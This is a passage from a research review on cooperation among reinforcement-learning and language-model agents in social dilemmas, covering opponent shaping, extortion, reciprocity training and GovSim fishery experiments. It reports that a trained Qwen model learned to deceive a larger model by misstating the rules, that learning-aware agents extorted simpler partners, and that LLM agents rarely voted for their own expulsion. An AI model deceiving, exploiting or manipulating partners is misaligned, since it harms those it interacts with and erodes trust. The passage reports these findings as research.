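Duque and colleagues also trained agents for the seven-player Commons Harvest and tested groups of five with two unfamiliar exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, while no other method scored above 0.94. The result depended on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as they could. At β = 1, agents guarded their own patches and fired at intruders, which gave the best test score. At β = 2, they left some apples on every patch and earned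 the most as a group. Choosing β is much like choosing the strength of a social preference.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of a tournament because it did not pass their reproduction checks.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why such selfish agents cooperate. They trained learning-aware agents that had no access to their partners' policies, rewards or learning rules. Each agent plays a long series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent remembers the whole series, and its training credits each action with returns from both the current game and later ones. It can therefore learn that an early action changed what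 its partner learned.

In practice, the partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel. With a batch of 100, one action has only about a hundredth of the influence on the partner's next update, but that update affects all 100 games that follow. The algorithm corrects for this by adding up the small effects. When Meulemans and colleagues removed this correction, the agents defected.

They identify two pressures on a learning-aware agent. The first comes from independent learners. The agent can *extort* them by making cooperation just rewarding enough for them while keeping most of the benefit. They used Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with 2 points added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns 0.

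Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates gives up 1 point per round and gets back 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average, for a net gain of 0.2. Constant defection would earn it 0, so it does better to cooperate. The extorter gets 2 points from its partner's cooperation and gives up 0.6 on average, for a net gain of 1.4, which is more than the 1 point it would get from full mutual cooperation.

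The second pressure appears when two extorters meet. If they kept these strategies, both would soon be defecting, because each sometimes defects after the other cooperates. But for every point an agent gives up by cooperating, its partner's responses return 1.2 points on average. Both can therefore gain by cooperating more often, and as one responds more generously, the other gains even more from cooperating. In the experiments, agents that had learned to extort independent learners became cooperative when they trained with each other.

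In a mixed population, independent learners give a learning-aware agent a reason to move from defection to extortion, and other learning-aware agents give it a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate. A population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Their policies did not change during the series of games that each could observe, so none could see that its behaviour affected what the others learned.

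This account also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts with the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled partner still resembles the real one, which is also a LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. In an experiment where the agents looked 20 steps ahead, this resemblance disappeared, and the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

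Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents led independent learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less. The independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods tested. Pairs of learning-aware agents from a mixed population divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than pairs trained by those other methods.

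### Varied partners with hidden identities

Weis and colleagues found that a simpler form of training could produce both pressures. Each agent remembered the current game, learned from its own reward and had no social preference. The agents did not play a series of games with a partner that updated between games, and their algorithms did not calculate how the partner would learn.

The game was again the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, played for 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had no information about which kind of partner they faced.

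The researchers tried A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains a network to predict the actions and rewards in a game. Predictive Policy Improvement then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions with better predicted results. Agents using either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learners, on average over ten random seeds.

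Two further experiments changed the training conditions but kept the agents' rewards the same. In one, the agents trained only with other learners. In the other, they still met varied partners, but the program identified each partner from the start, either by giving the exact probabilities of its fixed strategy or by marking it as a learner. In both experiments, the agents ended in mutual defection.

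When a partner's identity is hidden, an agent has to adapt during the game to do well. It tries some moves, observes the responses and adjusts. It does the same with other learners, so those learners can reward its cooperation in early rounds and get more of it later. An agent that knows whom it faces doesn't need to adapt. It can learn a separate reply to each fixed strategy and always defect against other learners, as agents do when they train only with learners.

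Every agent thus plays two roles. Within a game, it adapts quickly, much like an independent learner, so others can extort it. Over many games, its training rewards it for extorting others. Weis and colleagues checked each step of this explanation separately, using agents trained with Predictive Policy Improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and find a good reply within a game.
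2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of these extorters together, and both became cooperative.

The A2C agents were less reliable in the last step. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

The fixed length of the game is another reason for caution. If selfish players know which round is last, in theory they will defect in that round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as though the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end and then progressively earlier.

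These results fit with two experiments described earlier. Baker's agents also needed private uncertainty to learn reciprocity. Variety alone was not enough for the selfish agents of Madhushani and colleagues, whose partners in the prisoner's dilemma mostly did not respond to them.

### What happens to simpler partners

The same training that leads learning-aware agents to cooperate with one another also teaches them to exploit simpler learners. One example is the tournament Lee and colleagues published in November 2026. Their method, DUOS, searches for the learning rule itself. It uses a network to update the agent's policy after each match, based on what happened in that match. During a match, the agent observes only its own rewards and both players' moves.

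In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of the trained DUOS agent cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. Against an independent learner, the DUOS agent eventually cooperated in only 16.4 per cent of rounds, while its partner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. At these rates, the partner would have earned about 0.6 points per round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if both had always defected. When the researchers fixed the DUOS agent's policy at the one it had reached by the end of the first match, the partner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on the DUOS agent changing its policy over time.

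Language models can also learn to exploit their partners, as trained models did in all three games tested in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). A designer who cares about every player can't assume that a learning-aware agent will benefit its partners, even if it cooperates perfectly with copies of itself.

### Taking the partner's place

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, take a different approach. Their agent doesn't model how its partner learns. It predicts how the partner will respond to each action it could take, then uses its own value estimates to judge how good the result would be in the partner's place:

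Q^C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂(a), a)

In the first term, a is the agent's own action and b is the partner's. The second term swaps their places, with b̂(a) as the partner's predicted response to a. In a single round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an α of 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while exploiting one is worth 4 + 0 = 4. The method is much like the self-referenced altruism of Mohamed and colleagues, since both use an agent's own experience to estimate what an outcome is worth to someone else.

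An agent that follows only this cooperative policy is easy to exploit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 0.7 points per round against a selfish PPO partner's 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation.

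The next table gives the combined reward per round of a PPO agent and its partner. The switching agent learned its two policies either beforehand or while playing. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra points and the other player loses 2.

| Game | Two PPO agents | With a pre-trained switching agent | With a switching agent that is still learning | Best possible |
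|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Switching was less useful in CleanUp-lite. Two PPO agents had a combined reward of 14. Replacing one of them with an agent that always used the cooperative policy raised this to 18, while replacing it with a switching agent raised it only to 16, although results varied a lot between runs. The switching agent attempted about twice as many attacks as the cooperative one. Punishment does little good when the main difficulty is coordinating the work, and a partner frozen by an attack can't clean.

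The method also assumes that both players have the same actions and similar incentives. Their payoffs can differ in size, as they did in some experiments, but an agent would misjudge what helps a partner with quite different goals. The designer sets α, the threshold and the length of the punishment. So far the method handles only two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

### A selfish reward under chosen conditions

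These agents all keep their extrinsic rewards unchanged, but some of the methods include the partner's success elsewhere in the learning process. Morri and colleagues describe their cooperative values as a rough approximation of the two players' combined return, so the added term is effectively a social preference, even though it enters the value estimates instead of the reward. DUOS played against a copy of itself for 40 per cent of its initial training, and in those games it averaged the two agents' returns, which effectively gave it a team reward. Advantage Alignment is harder to classify, because it uses the partner's advantages but derives their weight from the agent's own interests.

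The experiments by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues are cleaner tests because neither uses the partner's return in the agent's reward or update. They show that social preferences are not always necessary, but also that a selfish reward is not enough on its own, since the same reward led to cooperation under some training conditions and defection under others. Weis and colleagues chose a long game, a memory that covered all of it, an even split between learners and fixed strategies, and hidden identities. These choices are all priors in the sense used here, and removing either the fixed strategies or the hidden identities made the agents defect.

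Such priors may still be better than a social preference. They affect only training, and the finished agent can cooperate with those who reciprocate without being exploited by those who don't. Its owner also has a selfish reason to use it. A fixed weight on others' rewards offers neither benefit, but it works in a single round and does not teach the agent to extort weaker partners. Outside the laboratory, an agent may meet varied partners without a designer's help, but the designer then can't control the mixture or be sure that it will lead to cooperation.

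### From pairs to large groups

Reciprocity is simplest between two players because each knows who helped or harmed it. Suppose seven agents play a game in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the others 2 points in total, split equally. Each agent that responds by cooperating returns only a third of a point to the first. At least four of the other six must notice and respond before the first agent makes a net gain, which is unlikely if each sees only part of the map.

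Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested learning-aware agents in groups of three to five. Groups with one such agent generally did better than groups of only independent learners, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. The agents struggled most in games that rewarded cooperation only if a majority took part. Adding more learning-aware agents did not reliably help. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were learning-aware. When learning-aware agents became a majority, they exploited the remaining independent learners so heavily that the group's total reward fell.

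In the version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, the sum of all the other agents' advantages replaces A²ₜ. An agent that has recently done badly therefore becomes less helpful to everyone, including those that cooperated. The method still did well in Commons Harvest, possibly because the agents with the best test score guarded separate patches. An agent that defends a patch, much like the territorial agents that Perolat and colleagues studied, doesn't need to know who overharvested elsewhere.

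*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Companies could spend money to reduce climate risks that affected them all. Under the simulation's default settings, even investors that cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores did not change the outcome, so the researchers made each dollar of spending 70 times as effective to create a real dilemma. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without a reward for environmental scores, while the companies spent less on reducing the risks. The method can therefore work with more than two agents, though eight is still a small group.

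In a larger population, knowing other agents' identities can hinder cooperation. This happened in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), where agents could choose their partners. A cooperative agent had to learn to avoid exploitation by many others, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit just one. Agents relied less on identity when they could see five or ten of a partner's past actions instead of one.

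Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. tested only pairs of agents. Their explanation requires each agent to noticeably affect what its partner does next, but in a large anonymous group a single agent may have almost no effect on what the others do.

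## Language-model agents: cooperative habits under reward training

A language model begins with social habits, whereas most agents in the earlier experiments began by acting at random. During *pretraining* the model learns to predict human text, which contains a great deal about promises, fairness and revenge. Its developers usually then train it further to be helpful. If these habits are strong enough, a designer may not need to build in a social preference.

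A language model can get a prior towards cooperation from three places: its habits, the instructions a designer puts in the prompt, and the reward the designer sets for further training. Instructions guide the model without changing it, while further training changes the model and can overwrite its habits.

### Habits before further training

Models differ in how cooperative they are to begin with. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) summarises an experiment in which seven models played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, often defected, while the other models mostly cooperated. This might be because reasoning models have usually had more reward training, but they also differ in other ways.

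*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game moral settings. In one version, contributions paid for the protection of users. GPT-4o-mini behaved most morally and Qwen3-235B least, but no model consistently behaved morally when doing so conflicted with its own payoff. A plain instruction can also override any cooperative habits a model has. When Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points, the models defected almost all the time unless they could sign contracts.

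A model may also cooperate in a famous game simply by retrieving a strategy it has read about, as Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They therefore built a shared-resource game that gives the agents no payoff table, so each has to learn the effects of harvesting and punishing from its own results and those of its peers.

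### Training each model on its own reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether cooperative habits persist through reward training. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models (4 to 8 billion parameters). Each model played against a copy of itself and learned only from its own points.

Their learning algorithm does without a critic. It plays each game K times with the same random events and compares the model's return in game k with its average return in the others:

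Aₖ = Gₖ − 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{m≠k} Gₘ

If the model did better than in the other games, the algorithm makes what it wrote in that game more likely in future.

The models played ten rounds of three two-player games:

- In the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt calls the actions A and B and never names the game, so that the models can't easily recognise it.
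- In *Split No-Comm*, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players know all the values.
- In *Trust-and-Split*, the players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send a message and then ask for a number of coins.

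In the last two games, the players do not have to reach an agreement. If they ask for p_a and p_b of the q available items, player a receives

q · p_a / max(q, p_a + p_b)

If both players ask for all ten coins in Trust-and-Split, each gets five. Those five coins are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 over many rounds. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other earns 100, and each averages 50.

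Very little altruism would be enough to reach the better result. A coin is worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand, so the other player gains by leaving the coin if it values its partner's points at more than a tenth of its own. The corresponding weight in a single round of the usual prisoner's dilemma was two thirds.

Even so, every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the payoff for constant defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores, which may reflect poor play rather than selfishness, and went straight to greedy play. The clearest evidence that training erased a cooperative habit therefore comes from the prisoner's dilemma and from the Qwen models in the other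 two games.

The training did little to protect the models' habits. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Piche and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the other games. A larger penalty might have preserved more cooperation, though it would have made it harder for the models to learn anything new.

### Summed rewards and easy victims

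The researchers also trained models on the sum of both players' points, the language-model version of a team reward. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. It includes results for Advantage Alignment, the learning rule from the previous section that rewards an agent for responding in kind to good and bad treatment.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
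|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two agents trained on the sum of their rewards cooperated almost perfectly. When one of these agents met a greedy agent, the greedy agent earned only 0.7 points more than a cooperator would have in its place, while the cooperative agent lost 32.4. An agent that left all the coins to its partner when it had the losing hand, but asked for all of them when it had the winning hand, would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner. The trained agents earned 17.5, so they probably gave coins away even when the coins were worth more to them. As in Melting Pot, a team reward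 taught agents to cooperate but not when to stop.

Larger models were also easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to earn points from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that stayed fixed and used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In one exchange, the larger model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and never raised the possibility that its partner was lying. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, similar exploitation began after about 150 steps.

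Models trained against copies of themselves were greedy but honest about their hands. Lying would have gained them little, because their partners asked for all the coins anyway. The new model could gain by deceiving a partner that responded to messages. Cooperative habits that include believing what others say can therefore leave a model vulnerable to deception.

### Training language models to reciprocate

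With Advantage Alignment, most of the Qwen models learned to cooperate with one another and to punish greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started by cooperating and lost little more than the first round to a partner that always defected. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 points with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. When paired with a greedy player, they earned 82.0 and the greedy player earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator in the same position earned 68.3, while the greedy player earned 141.7.

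The new agents took advantage of cooperators that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points against such a partner, while the partner earned 102.7. The learning-aware agents in the previous section also took advantage of partners that did not retaliate.

Piche and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using three training runs for each version.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
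|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the model became greedy in every run, even though it still trained against earlier versions of itself. The other two parts mattered mainly in one game each. Training against earlier versions prevented a collapse in Split No-Comm. Comparing games with the same random events made learning possible in Trust-and-Split, where the hands and messages make returns very noisy.

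Even the full method was not reliable. In the main experiments, two of the eight runs became greedy in each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the average of 41.6 combines two quite different outcomes. In the failed runs, the models' language deteriorated until they often ignored the required answer format. The same settings failed in all three runs with Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, whose answers became malformed.

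The strength of the added term, β, also had to differ between games, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. The model becomes greedy if β is too small. If β is too large, the model can increase the term by doing badly itself, because harm to its partner counts as a gain when its own record is poor.

The agents that learned to reciprocate were hard to exploit, even for a partner trained to do so. Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained a new model against them to maximize its own reward. The new model learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it the most. Selfish training had made pairs of models greedy, but it led to cooperation when the partner reciprocated.

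As a simpler alternative to training, the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, using detailed prompts for each game. The prompts produced roughly the intended behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but no robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model first had to work out whether its partner had cooperated.

### Instructions and the pressure to imitate success

Some instructions give language models only a general aim. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half for a selfish one. Each model described its strategy in ordinary language, then wrote it as a short program. The programs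 played 20-round games and received the number of players who had cooperated previously, but not their identities.

The method takes little compute because the model writes each strategy once instead of choosing every move. This allowed the researchers to study groups of up to 256 players. A developer could also inspect a strategy before deploying it.

In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 point doubles, and the group shares it equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players each give up 1 point. In the third game, players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly when they take too much. The next table shows how often the strategies cooperated across every possible sequence of their opponents' moves in short four-player games.

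| Model and instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instructions clearly worked, but they led to different strategies in different models. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies typically cooperated only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while the other two models' collective strategies needed about one cooperative opponent.

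A higher rate of cooperation did not always make a group more robust. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all were selfish, because these strategies cooperated readily until the final round. Groups of Claude or GPT strategies did badly when fewer than about 40 per cent of the strategies had collective instructions. In the shared-resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four but poorly in large ones. With 64 players, even when every strategy had collective instructions, the group reached only half of the possible range of welfare.

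Willis and colleagues next asked what would happen if people copied one another's choice of model and instructions. They simulated 512 users, whose assistants played in randomly formed groups. After four games, each user compared results with another user and copied that user's choices with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' total payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user whose peer earned 0.1 more would copy it 52.5 per cent of the time, and one whose peer earned 0.1 less would do so 47.5 per cent of the time. The pressure in a single generation is therefore slight, but the simulations ran for 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes kept every option available.

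| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective instructions, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective instructions, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best. In the collective-risk game with 64 players, the 23 per cent score is no better than constant defection, which would score about 24 per cent. Constant defection scores above 0 because the worst total occurs when the group falls one contribution short and all the other contributions are wasted.

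Small groups protected collective instructions because some groups of four consist entirely of cooperative strategies by chance, and these earn enough to attract imitators. A random group of 64 has practically no chance of being entirely cooperative. Wang and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately by matching cooperative agents with one another.

Selfish instructions also had a larger advantage in bigger groups, because a contributor in the public goods game gets back half of the point it contributes in a group of four but only about 3 per cent of it in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of mixing. The simulation left out communication, reputation and users' loyalty to a particular model, so real users may partly resist the pressure it describes.

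### GovSim and the shared fishery

Much of the research on language models and shared resources builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its best-known version, several models play fishers who share a lake. Each month they simultaneously decide how much to catch, then talk. The remaining fish multiply, up to the lake's capacity. A game lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the fish run out.

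If a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the remaining stock doubles each month, five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. The 2024 study found that most groups of models failed to preserve the resource. They did better with a prompt that Gupta and colleagues call "universalization", which told each agent what would happen if everyone fished more than a certain amount. The prompt did not change the agents' goals, so at least part of the failure came from not thinking through the consequences.

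Results from 2026 suggest that newer models still have this problem when resources are scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that refills fastest at a middle level. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent was instructed to maintain its own electricity supply and could not communicate with the others.

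All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, all three overdrew it. At 20 per cent, their early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and by rounds 5 to 7 it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents later had less energy for themselves.

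Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish agents would sustain the reserve if they planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, so the problem was not simply a conflict between selfish and collective interests. The models behaved more like selfish agents that gave future rewards much less weight. In the terms used earlier, the cause looks like a late payoff, so better planning might help more than altruism.

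### Rules that the agents write themselves

Agents can also try to solve the problem by making rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and any agent that ran out of both fish and savings dropped out permanently.

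Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. The main measure was the share of groups that completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A group could expel members and still count as a success.

When fish were plentiful, this share rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75.0 per cent with them. The difference was statistically significant before correcting for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035), but not after (p = 0.211). When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, the share was 0 per cent without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

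The agents could identify the kind of law that could save the group in the shrinking lake, one that expelled members. Across the three fisheries, 16.9 per cent of all proposals would have expelled a named member, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own bill if it turned out to expel them rather than a peer. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill expelled another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it expelled its author.

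Two changes each raised the success rate in the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent (11 of 40 groups), but the successful groups treated their members differently under each change. When the models could reason at greater length, all 11 successful groups had expelled members. When groups began with 100 units in a common treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members alive, mostly by redistributing the savings.

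The models' willingness to make sacrifices depended strongly on how the prompt presented the choice. When Rehm held the law and the situation fixed and added a single sentence about the agent's motives, approval of the agent's own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In another experiment, the models approved the same expulsion law 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion lay in the future. Because one sentence can change this prior so much, a designer can easily install it, but another user can remove it just as easily.

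### Assigned relationships and personas

Instructions can also describe how agents feel about each other. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents in GovSim whether they liked one another, trusted one another or were open to one another's proposals. They used four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and scored each group mainly on how long its fish lasted and how little it overfished.

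In groups of three, agents with fully positive relationships did clearly better than those with fully negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relationship type. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B. But positive relationships did not consistently help compared with stating no relationship. In groups of five, Llama often improved, GPT-4.1 barely changed, and the other two models improved in some arrangements and got worse in others. Even telling agents that their relationships were neutral produced different results from saying nothing. A designer should therefore compare a friendly prompt with one that states no relationship, since doing better than a hostile prompt is much easier.

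Designers also can't easily tell in advance whether an instruction will give a model the intended preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas that differed in their concern for their own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They estimated each persona's preferences from its play in three social dilemmas, allowing for short-sighted planning, random choices and a tendency to repeat earlier actions.

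The estimates broadly matched the personas, though with differences between models and games. Estimates from one game also helped predict behaviour in the others. But preferences measured with 15 standard tests, such as dividing money, did not reliably predict play in the dilemmas. A designer who wants to know whether a fairness instruction works should therefore watch the model play a similar game, not just ask it to divide money.

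### Moral rewards for language models

Designers can also put a social preference into the training reward, as earlier researchers did with small networks. Tennant et al., in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, present such intrinsic rewards as a transparent and inexpensive way to give a model explicit values. Developers usually infer values from people's preferences between the model's answers instead, which leaves those values implicit. Tennant et al. object that hand-written rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users, so they propose combining them with rewards learned from people.

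Utilitarian and deontological ethics lead to different rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian reward depends on consequences and might be the sum of both players' points. As with strong altruism, the agent then always cooperates and is easy to exploit. A deontological reward depends on whether the agent's actions follow a rule. It might subtract 3 points when the agent defects against a partner that cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating, but defecting would still be the better reply to a defector. This reward turns the game into a Stag Hunt, as guilt did.

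*Pedagogical Games* is the most relevant test of whether such values carry over to new situations. It describes training a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This benefit appeared after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on reciprocity between pairs, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability.

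In two-player games, Piche and colleagues' agents learned to resist exploitation, which is a different skill from avoiding harm to someone who cannot retaliate. A designer may want both, and training for one may not produce the other, which complicates the case for reciprocity.

*MoralReason* (2025) also rewarded moral reasoning directly, using reinforcement learning to train models on written dilemmas and then testing them on unfamiliar ones. Utilitarian training raised the model's score for utilitarian reasoning from about 0.21 to 0.96, and deontological training raised its score for deontological reasoning from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, had little effect, apparently because the original model already favored that kind of reasoning. However, a model loses nothing by choosing the moral answer to a written dilemma,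 so high scores do not show that it would give up points in a game to act morally.

A different method trains the model to imitate examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on examples generated from a formula for an agent's preferences. The rational version's formula had no social or moral terms, while the moral version's included a moral term with a weight of 0.5. A fairly small set of examples substantially changed the models' estimated preferences, but both versions still sometimes chose actions that did not fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

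### How well each prior survives further optimisation

Habits from pretraining are the least secure when a model is later trained on its own payoff. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, this training eliminated the models' initial cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although it changed only a small set of added parameters. Someone who trains a model to negotiate for a company could accidentally eliminate its cooperative habits in the same way.

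Instructions work for as long as they stay in the prompt. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users in large groups mostly abandoned collective instructions because selfish ones earned more, though no model's parameters changed. An instruction is safe from this pressure only if users cannot change it or have no reason to.

During training, the reward had the strongest effect on the models' behavior. Models that started with the same habits became greedy when trained on their own rewards, unconditionally cooperative on summed rewards, and mostly reciprocal with Advantage Alignment. But these studies do not report what happens when a model trained on a moral or summed reward is retrained on its own payoff. Since training models on their own payoff removed their original habits, it could plausibly remove the newer ones too.

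A reciprocal model may be safer in this respect. If one such model trains again while its partners keep reciprocating, it still earns more reward by cooperating, as the new model did against the frozen agents. But if all the models train again at once, their reciprocity may weaken before it can discourage defection. Nobody in these studies ran that experiment, and they mostly used small or inexpensive models, well short of the strongest available in late 2026.
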